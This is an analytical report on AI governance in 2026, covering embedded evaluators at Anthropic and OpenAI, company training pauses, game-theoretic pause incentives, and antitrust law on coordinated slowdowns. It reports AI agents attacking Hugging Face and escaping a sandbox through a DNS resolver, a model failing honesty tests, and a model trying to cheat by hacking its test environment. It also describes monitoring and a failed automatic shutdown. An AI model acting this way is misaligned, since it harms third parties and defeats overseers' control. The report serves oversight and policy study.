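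On 15 October, the company announced that it had begun giving METR similar access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. The company therefore wants evaluators to see the evidence and give the public their conclusions. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

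Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and desks. They can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic gave up the veto it had held over METR's earlier review, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. It can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

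Between 12 August and 29 October, METR used high access to Anthropic to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studied internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

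A doubling of Anthropic's pace of progress could cross the threshold for automated research in its safety policy. The company's public August report put the speed-up from AI at less than double. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version that METR read, and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders could not have known how close the decision was without access to the private report.

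But the public has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a good reason, since publishing ways to make AI research faster would defeat the purpose of slowing down. But a company could give the same reason for removing almost anything embarrassing about its research, and readers couldn't tell whether it was true.

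### OpenAI's narrower version

Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. The company announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will study whether models try to undermine their developers' control, Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models.

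The terms for two of these groups are much tighter than METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | Nearly that of the company's own risk team | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, and selected tests and transcripts |
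| Limits on publication | Some redactions | Redactions; what staff say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Redactions; no results about internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit, because outsiders know least about a model in the months before its release. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside OpenAI's management will see them, but the public won't.

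NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo Research's evaluators have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four groups could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. These restrictions matter most for promises about conduct. Evaluators can't tell from a model's test scores that a manager cancelled a test. They might learn this from an employee, but employees may be less willing to speak if their employer has to know about the conversation.

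OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators, since nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but argued that the programme fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, which does not require Google, Meta or the other signatories to give an assessor a desk or the access an employee has.

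### What a bank supervisor can do

Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent, but bank supervisors have powers that his evaluators lack. In the United States, examiners have a legal right to see a bank's books and question its officers, and the bank can't dismiss them. If they find dangerous practices, their agency can fine the bank, remove its managers or order it to stop. An evaluator at Anthropic who finds a broken promise can object and publish the objection, subject to redactions.

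*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. It adds that proposing METR as a meaningful check looks like an attempt to evade oversight. The first criticism is right, at least until a law makes embedded evaluators compulsory. But Amodei has asked for such a law, which is hard to reconcile with an attempt to evade oversight.

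Bank supervision also has weaknesses. American supervisors generally keep their findings confidential, so the public may learn of a problem only when a bank fails, whereas METR can publish its conclusions. Supervisors may also be slow to use their powers. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's review. An AI evaluator with legal powers would still need to be willing to use them against a company that much of the economy depended on.

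### How independent are the evaluators?

*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though Anthropic would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or the government. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In its October update, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is a huge firm with many other clients, but it has more to lose from a quarrel with Anthropic than an evaluator should.

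METR took no payment for its study of Anthropic's research, Bot Mutiny reported, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI. METR can afford to refuse because it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. This partly answers Dave Karpf's worry that evaluators would depend on the company for their salaries. But AI companies give METR free use of their models and access to their systems. If a company withdrew these after a harsh report, METR would lose much of what it needs for its work.

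Personal ties are another problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the legal standards of independence for accountants. In a field this small, a rule that strict might exclude many of the people who know how to do the work. OpenAI's rules for assessors cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which could make assessors less tempted to please a future employer.

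Goodfire is closer to a contractor. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not rely on it as a check on OpenAI's promises.

Companies also control the conditions of outside assessments. OpenAI has to approve each Transluce employee who takes part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), it also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but much less so for evidence that the company broke a promise.

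There are also too few evaluators. METR has six people inside Anthropic, is also assessing OpenAI, and has worked with Google, Meta and Amazon, so its mistakes could affect what the public believes about most of the leading developers. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. This could produce many more evaluators, but they would start their careers in a field partly funded by one of the companies they assess.

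### Licensed auditors and government evaluators

Evaluators can reduce some of these problems without a new law. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to publicly explain the limits of its work. Refusing access would then do some damage to a company's reputation.

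Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them and report publicly on the results. OpenAI's pilot includes the claim that its models have not attempted subversion during internal use. This is much easier to test than a promise to "empower" a safety team, because an evaluator with the right records could find a counterexample.

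Only a law can stop a company from ending the arrangement when it becomes uncomfortable. The law that Amodei proposes would also allow the government to license outside testers, which would let it remove any who were incompetent or biased. But if companies could choose among the licensed testers, they might favour the most lenient. Government evaluators would avoid that problem, but the US testing centre, CAISI, may lack the resources. Officials who want their country to win an AI race also have a reason to overlook dangers.

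A public authority could instead assign licensed evaluators to companies and receive the evaluators' reports unredacted. Companies could still remove trade secrets from the published versions, but officials who had read the full reports could tell whether a company had also removed evidence of a broken promise.

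## What happens when one company pauses?

A company that pauses gives up something it could have sold or learned, so a pause should be better evidence of caution than a published policy. How much better depends on what the company stopped, why it stopped, and what it had to do before carrying on. The main cases since 2019 differ a lot:

| Case | What the company stopped | Trigger | Condition for going on | Length | Cost |
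|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Release of the full model | Fear of fake news and other misuse | No fixed test; OpenAI watched how people used smaller versions | Almost nine months | Little, as OpenAI had no products |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | General release | A leap in hacking ability | In practice, safeguards that diverted some requests | About two months, until a similar model went on sale | Wider sales in that time |
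| OpenAI's training, July 2026 | Reinforcement learning on its newest models | The Hugging Face breach | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Large, but with no figure |
| Astra, August 2026 | Internal work below a stricter security standard | Possible Critical hacking ability | Meeting that standard | Under four weeks until release; some work stayed on hold | Part of the cost above |
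| OpenAI's training, September 2026 | Training, evaluations and tool use by its strongest models | An agent's escape on 20 September | A confirmed fix and more attack tests | 11 days | Delays, and one abandoned training run |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Release planned for October | Failed tests, including tests of honesty | OpenAI released a successor instead | Less than seven weeks | Sales of a newer model in that time |
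| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Start of pre-training | General safety concerns, with no incident | Not before January 2027 | At least a month from the announcement | Some ground lost to rivals, with no figure |

### Holding back a finished model

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fluent text, but held back the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. The company released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

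OpenAI could not have held the model back for much longer. In August, two Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full-size model, which took about $50,000 of cloud computing to train. The delay still gave researchers about six months to study how convincing people found the model's text and work on ways to detect it. Some critics thought OpenAI mainly wanted publicity. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, so the case is weak evidence of how a company behaves when a model is dangerous. But it shows how quickly others can undo a pause when a model is cheap to copy.

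Anthropic had a better reason to hold back Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, it limited the model to selected organisations, which would use it to secure their software under a programme called Project Glasswing. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by the research group Epoch AI (2026), examined the public evidence and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

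Defenders therefore had about two months with the model before the public got anything similar. That helps only if they can repair flaws that quickly, and Anthropic can't make thousands of software maintainers work faster. In November, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list and 4,866 more that the company had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

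### OpenAI stops training twice

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 came at an earlier stage, during training. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on 20 July the company discovered a swarm of its agents attacking Hugging Face and moved to shut the swarm down. OpenAI then stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code and decided case by case which other work could resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

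On 7 August, OpenAI added a second set of limits because it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview for similar reasons four months earlier, but it had already finished that model and could show it to chosen partners.

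Despite these limits, OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But in August its safety lead, Mia Glaese, said in an interview that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, 2026). OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August but still held back some smaller experiments.

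Six days later, OpenAI began releasing Astra in phases and said that the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced ones (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*).

The company paused again the same month. On 20 September, an agent working on a research question in a sealed test environment found that it could use a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into numerical ones. It used the resolver to ask a public chatbot for help. This did little damage, but the company had spent the summer trying to make that kind of escape impossible.

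OpenAI announced its second pause five days later. The pause covered training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses). It decided not to resume training the escaped model and planned a new run with improved alignment.

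OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported. That was 11 days after the escape, by the count in Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). (KSL dates the escape to 2 September, but OpenAI's incident report gives the 20th.)

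OpenAI gave its reasons in a blog post on 23 October. It had set AI agents to attack its training environment, and they found flaws in almost every service that still had some outside connection, such as those for logging and checking identities. The company patched the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. It also cut off internet access during frontier training until it has safeguards it considers sufficient, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026). Cutting off access was a sensible response to an uncertain danger, because the company did not have to assume that its models would behave well online. But OpenAI alone decided that it had met its condition for resuming. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

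While training was stopped, OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026) reports that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. Euronews' *OpenAI postpones release of latest AI model over security concerns* (2026) described the release as postponed. Either word fits, because by 17 November the company had released a successor, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* called "our new frontier model for your hardest projects".

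OpenAI's safety framework requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model with dangerous abilities, so the release implies that the company thought GPT-6.2 Astra had them. For an outsider, the most useful further evidence would be the results of the same honesty tests on both models, along with any changes to the tests or the passing score in between.

### Anthropic delays a run that has not begun

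Anthropic's delay in November was unusual because no incident prompted it. The company put off making a model that might be harder to control. Lotz reported that pre-training had not begun and that Dario Amodei stressed the decision was proactive. Amodei argued that AI was now overtaking people "in domain after domain" and that developers needed to slow down enough to steer it safely. OpenAI, by contrast, stopped training after its agents had escaped.

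A pause without an incident is also harder to judge. After an escape, outsiders can ask whether the company has fixed the flaw that allowed it. Anthropic wants to address general concerns about safety and security, which it could study for a month or a decade. January is only the earliest date, so the company may wait longer, but outsiders can't tell from a date alone how safe the model has to be. It is also unclear how much time Anthropic is giving up. The delay is a real sacrifice if the company had been ready to start in November, but it may amount to only a few days if the company would not have been ready until late December.

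During the company's experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research, researchers can presumably keep using the previous one, so the wait sets them back by much less than two weeks. If the new model would let them work 20% faster, they would do 14 days' work at the old pace instead of 16.8, a loss of less than three days. If it doubled their speed, they would lose 14 days' work at the old pace, or a week's work at the new one. The wait therefore slows research more as AI does more of it, which is the situation Amodei is most worried about, but two weeks would still slow it only slightly.

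### Restricting findings without stopping research

OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps digital messages and payments secure. In December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, asked them to pause this research and limit further work to a small team that coordinated with the NSA, according to a New York Times report cited in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

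On 5 December, the companies published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and they did not announce a pause.

Continuing research while restricting its findings is sometimes better than pausing. If a flaw exists whether or not anyone studies it, more research may help people replace the vulnerable system in time. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argued for careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Her argument is strongest for flaws that others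 are about to find anyway, and weaker for an attack that only the most advanced models could discover, because the companies could delay the danger by not looking for it. In both cases, restricting findings is a safeguard and should not count as a pause.

### Why each company might continue

A company might refuse to pause even when it believes the danger is real. Suppose two companies are developing frontier models, and each would lose 100 in a disaster. If both continue, the chance of a disaster is 10%. If only one pauses, it falls to 8%, and if both pause, it falls to 2%. A company that pauses alone also loses 10 to its rival, for example in customers.

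If both continue, each expects to lose 10% of 100, which is 10. If one pauses alone, its expected loss from a disaster falls to 8, but it also loses 10 in business, for a total of 18. Its rival gains 10 in business and expects to lose 8 from a disaster, so it comes out 2 ahead. The table gives one company's expected result in each case, along with the results if a disaster cost each company 1,000:

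| This company | Its rival | Disaster costs 100 | Disaster costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues | Continues | −10 | −100 |
| Pauses | Continues | −18 | −90 |
| Continues | Pauses | +2 | −70 |
| Pauses | Pauses | −2 | −20 |

When a disaster counts as a loss of 100, each company does better by continuing, whatever its rival does. If the rival continues, a company expects to lose 10 by continuing and 18 by pausing. If the rival pauses, it expects to gain 2 by continuing and lose 2 by pausing. So both continue and each expects to lose 10, although both would prefer to pause together and lose only 2.

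At 1,000, each company does better by pausing. Pausing reduces its expected loss from 100 to 90 if its rival continues, and from 70 to 20 if its rival pauses. Neither needs a promise from the other, because the danger now outweighs the lost business.

Between these cases, each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A company that pauses while its rival continues loses 10 and cuts the chance of disaster by two percentage points, so pausing is worthwhile only if it would lose more than 500 in a disaster. If the rival is pausing too, the chance falls by six points, and pausing is worthwhile if the company would lose more than about 167. If each would lose 300, for instance, each would pause if it could trust the other to do the same. An agreement can help when the loss is between these two thresholds, as it did for the biologists who halted some genetics experiments together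 in 1974.

These sums cover only the companies. Suppose the disaster costs each company 100 and the public 10,000. One company's pause would then reduce the public's expected loss by 200 and make that company worse off by only 8, but the company would still have no financial reason to pause. A firm can lose no more than it owns, so the gap between the public's losses and the company's is likely to be widest in the worst disasters.

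The example also helps explain why companies take short pauses more readily than long ones. If a two-week pause cost a company 1 instead of 10 and reduced the danger by the same amount, the company would benefit from pausing alone even if a disaster cost only 100. A short pause may well reduce the danger that much when the problem is a flaw in the company's own systems. OpenAI could keep its agents from escaping again by switching them off, whatever Anthropic or Google did. A company that wants to slow AI progress in general gets far less from pausing alone, because its rivals can keep advancing.

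The figure of 8% is the most doubtful part. Anthropic warns in its safety policy that if careful developers stop, the least careful ones may set the pace. If one company's pause put a reckless rival in the lead, the chance of disaster might rise to 11% instead of falling to 8%. In that case, even a company that cared only about the public should continue. Companies have an interest in believing that their rivals are reckless, so the argument is much stronger if the company can point to a rival that is close behind and has weaker safeguards.

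### Did rivals slow down?

There is little evidence that any company slowed down because another had. The day after OpenAI explained its summer pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios also reported that both companies were taking precautions, such as giving models to selected partners first, but that neither was stopping.

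Less than two weeks later, news broke that Anthropic had also paused some training, but it had done so because of its own agents' unauthorised behaviour on the internet. OpenAI's pause might have made Anthropic readier to stop, since a pause looks less like an admission of failure when a rival has paused too. That influence is hard to separate from the effect of the incidents, which happened at several companies over the same summer.

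Anthropic's next delay came two months after OpenAI's September stop. OpenAI's leaders echoed the concerns the same day, but Lotz's account mentions no matching delay at OpenAI. Leaders of several companies had endorsed a slower pace in September, but that doesn't show whether they can slow down together.

Restricted releases may have spread more easily than training pauses. When OpenAI launched Astra, it first gave the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. OpenAI may not have been copying anyone, since its own framework required protections for a model this capable. But rivals can match a restricted release more easily than a training pause, because they can keep selling access to the model's other abilities.

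The lack of a response doesn't prove that a pause by one company has no effect on rivals. OpenAI's pauses were short, and the company announced the first one after most of its training had resumed. A competitor that heard about it on 18 August had little time to respond.

### What the companies did with the time

OpenAI has reported that it tightened monitoring and security during its summer pause. Before the Hugging Face breach, it had focused its monitoring on the internal work it considered most dangerous. By 18 August, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools that involved its stronger models. Staff were expected to stop an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. OpenAI also isolated its research systems more strictly and moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first.

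OpenAI should have done some of this work before the attack. It believes that the safeguards already on its public products would have prevented the breach, but it had not applied them to the models involved because it expected the sandbox to contain those models. The pause gave the company time to bring its internal safeguards closer to those on its public products.

The September escape unintentionally tested these improvements. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff took about two and a half more hours to end the run by hand, TechSpot reported. The company had become better at detecting escapes but still struggled to stop them. Kahn judged the summer's security improvements insufficient, which is hard to dispute, although a longer pause might not have uncovered the problem either. OpenAI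 found the remaining flaws by attacking its own systems, which it could have done just as intensively in August.

Astra did much better in testing than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, OpenAI gave the models very difficult hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol. But OpenAI credits much of Astra's alignment to long-running work, some of it dating back to pre-training, so a two-week pause can explain only part of the improvement. The agent that escaped in September was also an internal research model, and good results for a released product are weak evidence that an unreleased one will stay in its sandbox.

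OpenAI also reviewed its models' earlier activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, KSL reported. It probably did not need to pause training to do this, but the warnings gave the organisations a chance to find and repair any damage.

### Telling caution from an ordinary delay

AI companies may delay a model because they are short of chips, disappointed with the results, or content to keep selling the current one, and they can present any of these delays as caution. Caution can also coincide with self-interest. A dishonest model makes a bad product, and agents that attack strangers can lead to lawsuits, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to drop GPT-6.1 Astra and to stop its agents in September. The public benefits from those decisions whatever the motive, but the motive matters more for predicting what the company will do when safety and profit conflict.

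A good test of a pause is whether the company was ready to do the work it stopped, with a schedule, a team and the necessary chips already in place. Anthropic could show this by giving an evaluator its earlier plan for the run it has put off. Without such a plan, a company could announce a pause in work it did not yet intend to start.

A company should also make clear its reason for stopping and its condition for resuming before it knows how convenient they will be. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed that a developer pause certain work whenever a model fails a set of tests for dangerous abilities, study the problem, put precautions in place, and resume only after meeting safety thresholds. They also proposed that other developers pause related work, but the rules for a single company are useful even if no others join in. OpenAI's September stop came fairly close to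 following these rules. It had a specific trigger and conditions that the company could fail to meet, and OpenAI gave up a training run instead of restarting it. Anthropic's November delay follows them less closely, because its reason, safety and security concerns, is broad, and its January end date will arrive whether or not anyone has resolved those concerns.

How the company uses its chips during the pause would be some of the best evidence of whether the pause serves safety. If it moves them from the paused run to alignment research and security tests, it is probably using the time for safety. If it moves them to another commercial model, the pause may be little more than a change of priorities. Idle chips would show that the company was making a sacrifice, but not that it was making anything safer.

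Outsiders then need to see why the company decided to resume. Three days before OpenAI restarted training, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those that aviation and nuclear companies use. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework for them. If the company published even a partial safety case each time it resumed training, critics could compare its evidence with the condition it had set for itself.

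Some of the evidence would have to stay confidential, because describing an unrepaired security hole could help an attacker, but embedded evaluators could check it. When the delayed run begins, METR's staff inside Anthropic may be able to find out when Anthropic originally meant to start it, how it used its researchers and chips in the meantime, and whether anything had changed by January.

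## Can rival companies slow down together?

Some companies would pause if they could trust their rivals to do the same, so an agreement might lead to a pause that no company would make alone. In the summer and autumn of 2026, many people in the industry called for an agreement of this kind, but they did not all want the same thing, and most promised very little.

### Who endorsed what

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling how fast automated AI research advances. They did not ask any company to slow down. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Some employees went further in personal comments, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that "we must coordinate to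 slow down the race".

On 12 September, four industry leaders backed a slower pace, and Berkowitz recorded what each said:

| Speaker | What he endorsed | What he left open |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Slower growth in capabilities, embedded evaluators, and limits agreed between companies | The size of any limit |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | Amodei's essay, with the words "Dario is right" | What his own company would do |
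| Sam Altman, OpenAI | The need to "pace the frontier" | How, and by how much |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction of Amodei's essay | The details, which he said "need working through" |

Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators, and Altman soon said OpenAI would do the same. Two days after the essay, Altman added that OpenAI would not wait for a law or an antitrust exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The three companies have since planned a standards body, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published data on how fast their models are improving. But by early December, the companies had not announced any shared limit. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice.

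### Competition law in the United States

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between rivals, such as price-fixing, without asking whether the agreement did any good. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

If OpenAI and Google agreed not to release a better model before June, their customers would wait longer for one, and neither company would have to worry about the other releasing first. A court could treat this as an agreement to limit output, one of the types of agreement that courts condemn most readily.

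Arguing that a joint slowdown is for safety might not protect companies from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an association had stopped its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies could argue that their agreement makes better products possible, but the claim that competition between them may kill people is the kind of argument the Court told the engineers to take to Congress.

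The chief executives' statements have already led to a lawsuit. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not claim that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. They seek triple damages, which the Sherman Act allows.

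The public statements alone look like weak evidence of an agreement to hold back products, because praising a rival's essay is not such an agreement and OpenAI released a stronger model two months later. The private talks that Lehane confirmed could matter more if they covered release dates or training plans. Even a weak lawsuit may make company lawyers wary of such talks.

Competition law allows a lot of cooperation on safety. Companies can usually warn one another about a security flaw or an escaped agent, and they can develop tests together, because neither shows a rival how hard it needs to compete. Sharing future release dates, planned training runs or computing budgets is riskier, since a company that knows its rival will be late can compete less hard. An independent body could collect such figures and publish only totals. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*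 argues that several existing legal routes give companies more room to cooperate than the debate about an antitrust waiver suggests.

A company that wants reassurance can describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge the plan. The letter doesn't stop customers from suing. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection, because it lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. AI companies could use it for a slowdown only if the president supported one. The government used the act in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.

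Congress could also pass an antitrust exemption for specified discussions, ideally with an expiry date and government officials present. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the companies want protection from competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that seek both safety rules and antitrust exemptions. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse".

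Ferguson is right to be suspicious of a broad exemption, but the two requests are compatible. A company that wants everyone to slow down could reasonably ask for a law and, until there is one, for permission to make an agreement.

In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), antitrust experts mostly opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted official guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that reduced competition. Another thought the best policy was to regulate AI directly. The Chamber lobbies for business, but these answers do little to favour the AI companies.

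Direct regulation would largely avoid the problem. If a law required each developer to stop at a certain threshold, developers would not need an agreement with each other. Companies are generally free to lobby together for such a law.

### Competition law in the European Union

The EU's rule fits a joint slowdown even more closely. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, and its examples include agreements to limit or control "technical development".

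BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group had technology that could clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, but they agreed not to compete on using its full potential. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The case shows that rivals can break EU law by agreeing to improve their products more slowly, even if they never discuss prices. It differs from an AI pause because AI companies would be holding back a technology they thought dangerous, not one that made their products cleaner.

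EU law has a more explicit exception than American law. It allows an agreement that improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, as long as the agreement gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only necessary restrictions and does not eliminate competition. In 1999, the Commission used this exception to let manufacturers agree to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient washing machines, citing lower electricity bills and less pollution.

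AI companies could argue that a short pause to repair a dangerous model resembles the washing machine agreement. They would have to show that no company could have repaired its own model without an agreement, and that users would benefit enough to make up for the delay. An open-ended slowdown by all the leading companies would be much harder to defend, partly because it might leave little competition.

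The Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, and companies do not break Article 101 by doing what a law forces them to do. But companies that sold their models in Europe would still need to satisfy the Commission, even if they had an American exemption.

### What would they limit?

Even with legal permission, the companies would have to choose what to limit. Computing power seems the obvious choice because auditors can count chips, but models would keep getting stronger under a fixed limit if algorithms improved. Suppose the companies agreed not to train any model with more than 10^26 operations, the level above which California's SB 53 counts a model as a frontier model. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a training run at the limit would be worth 3 × 10^26 of today's operations after one year and 9 × 10^26 after two.

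This is close to what has happened. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that his colleague Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 operations, often much less, including some models that advanced the frontier. The agreement above would not have delayed any of these models.

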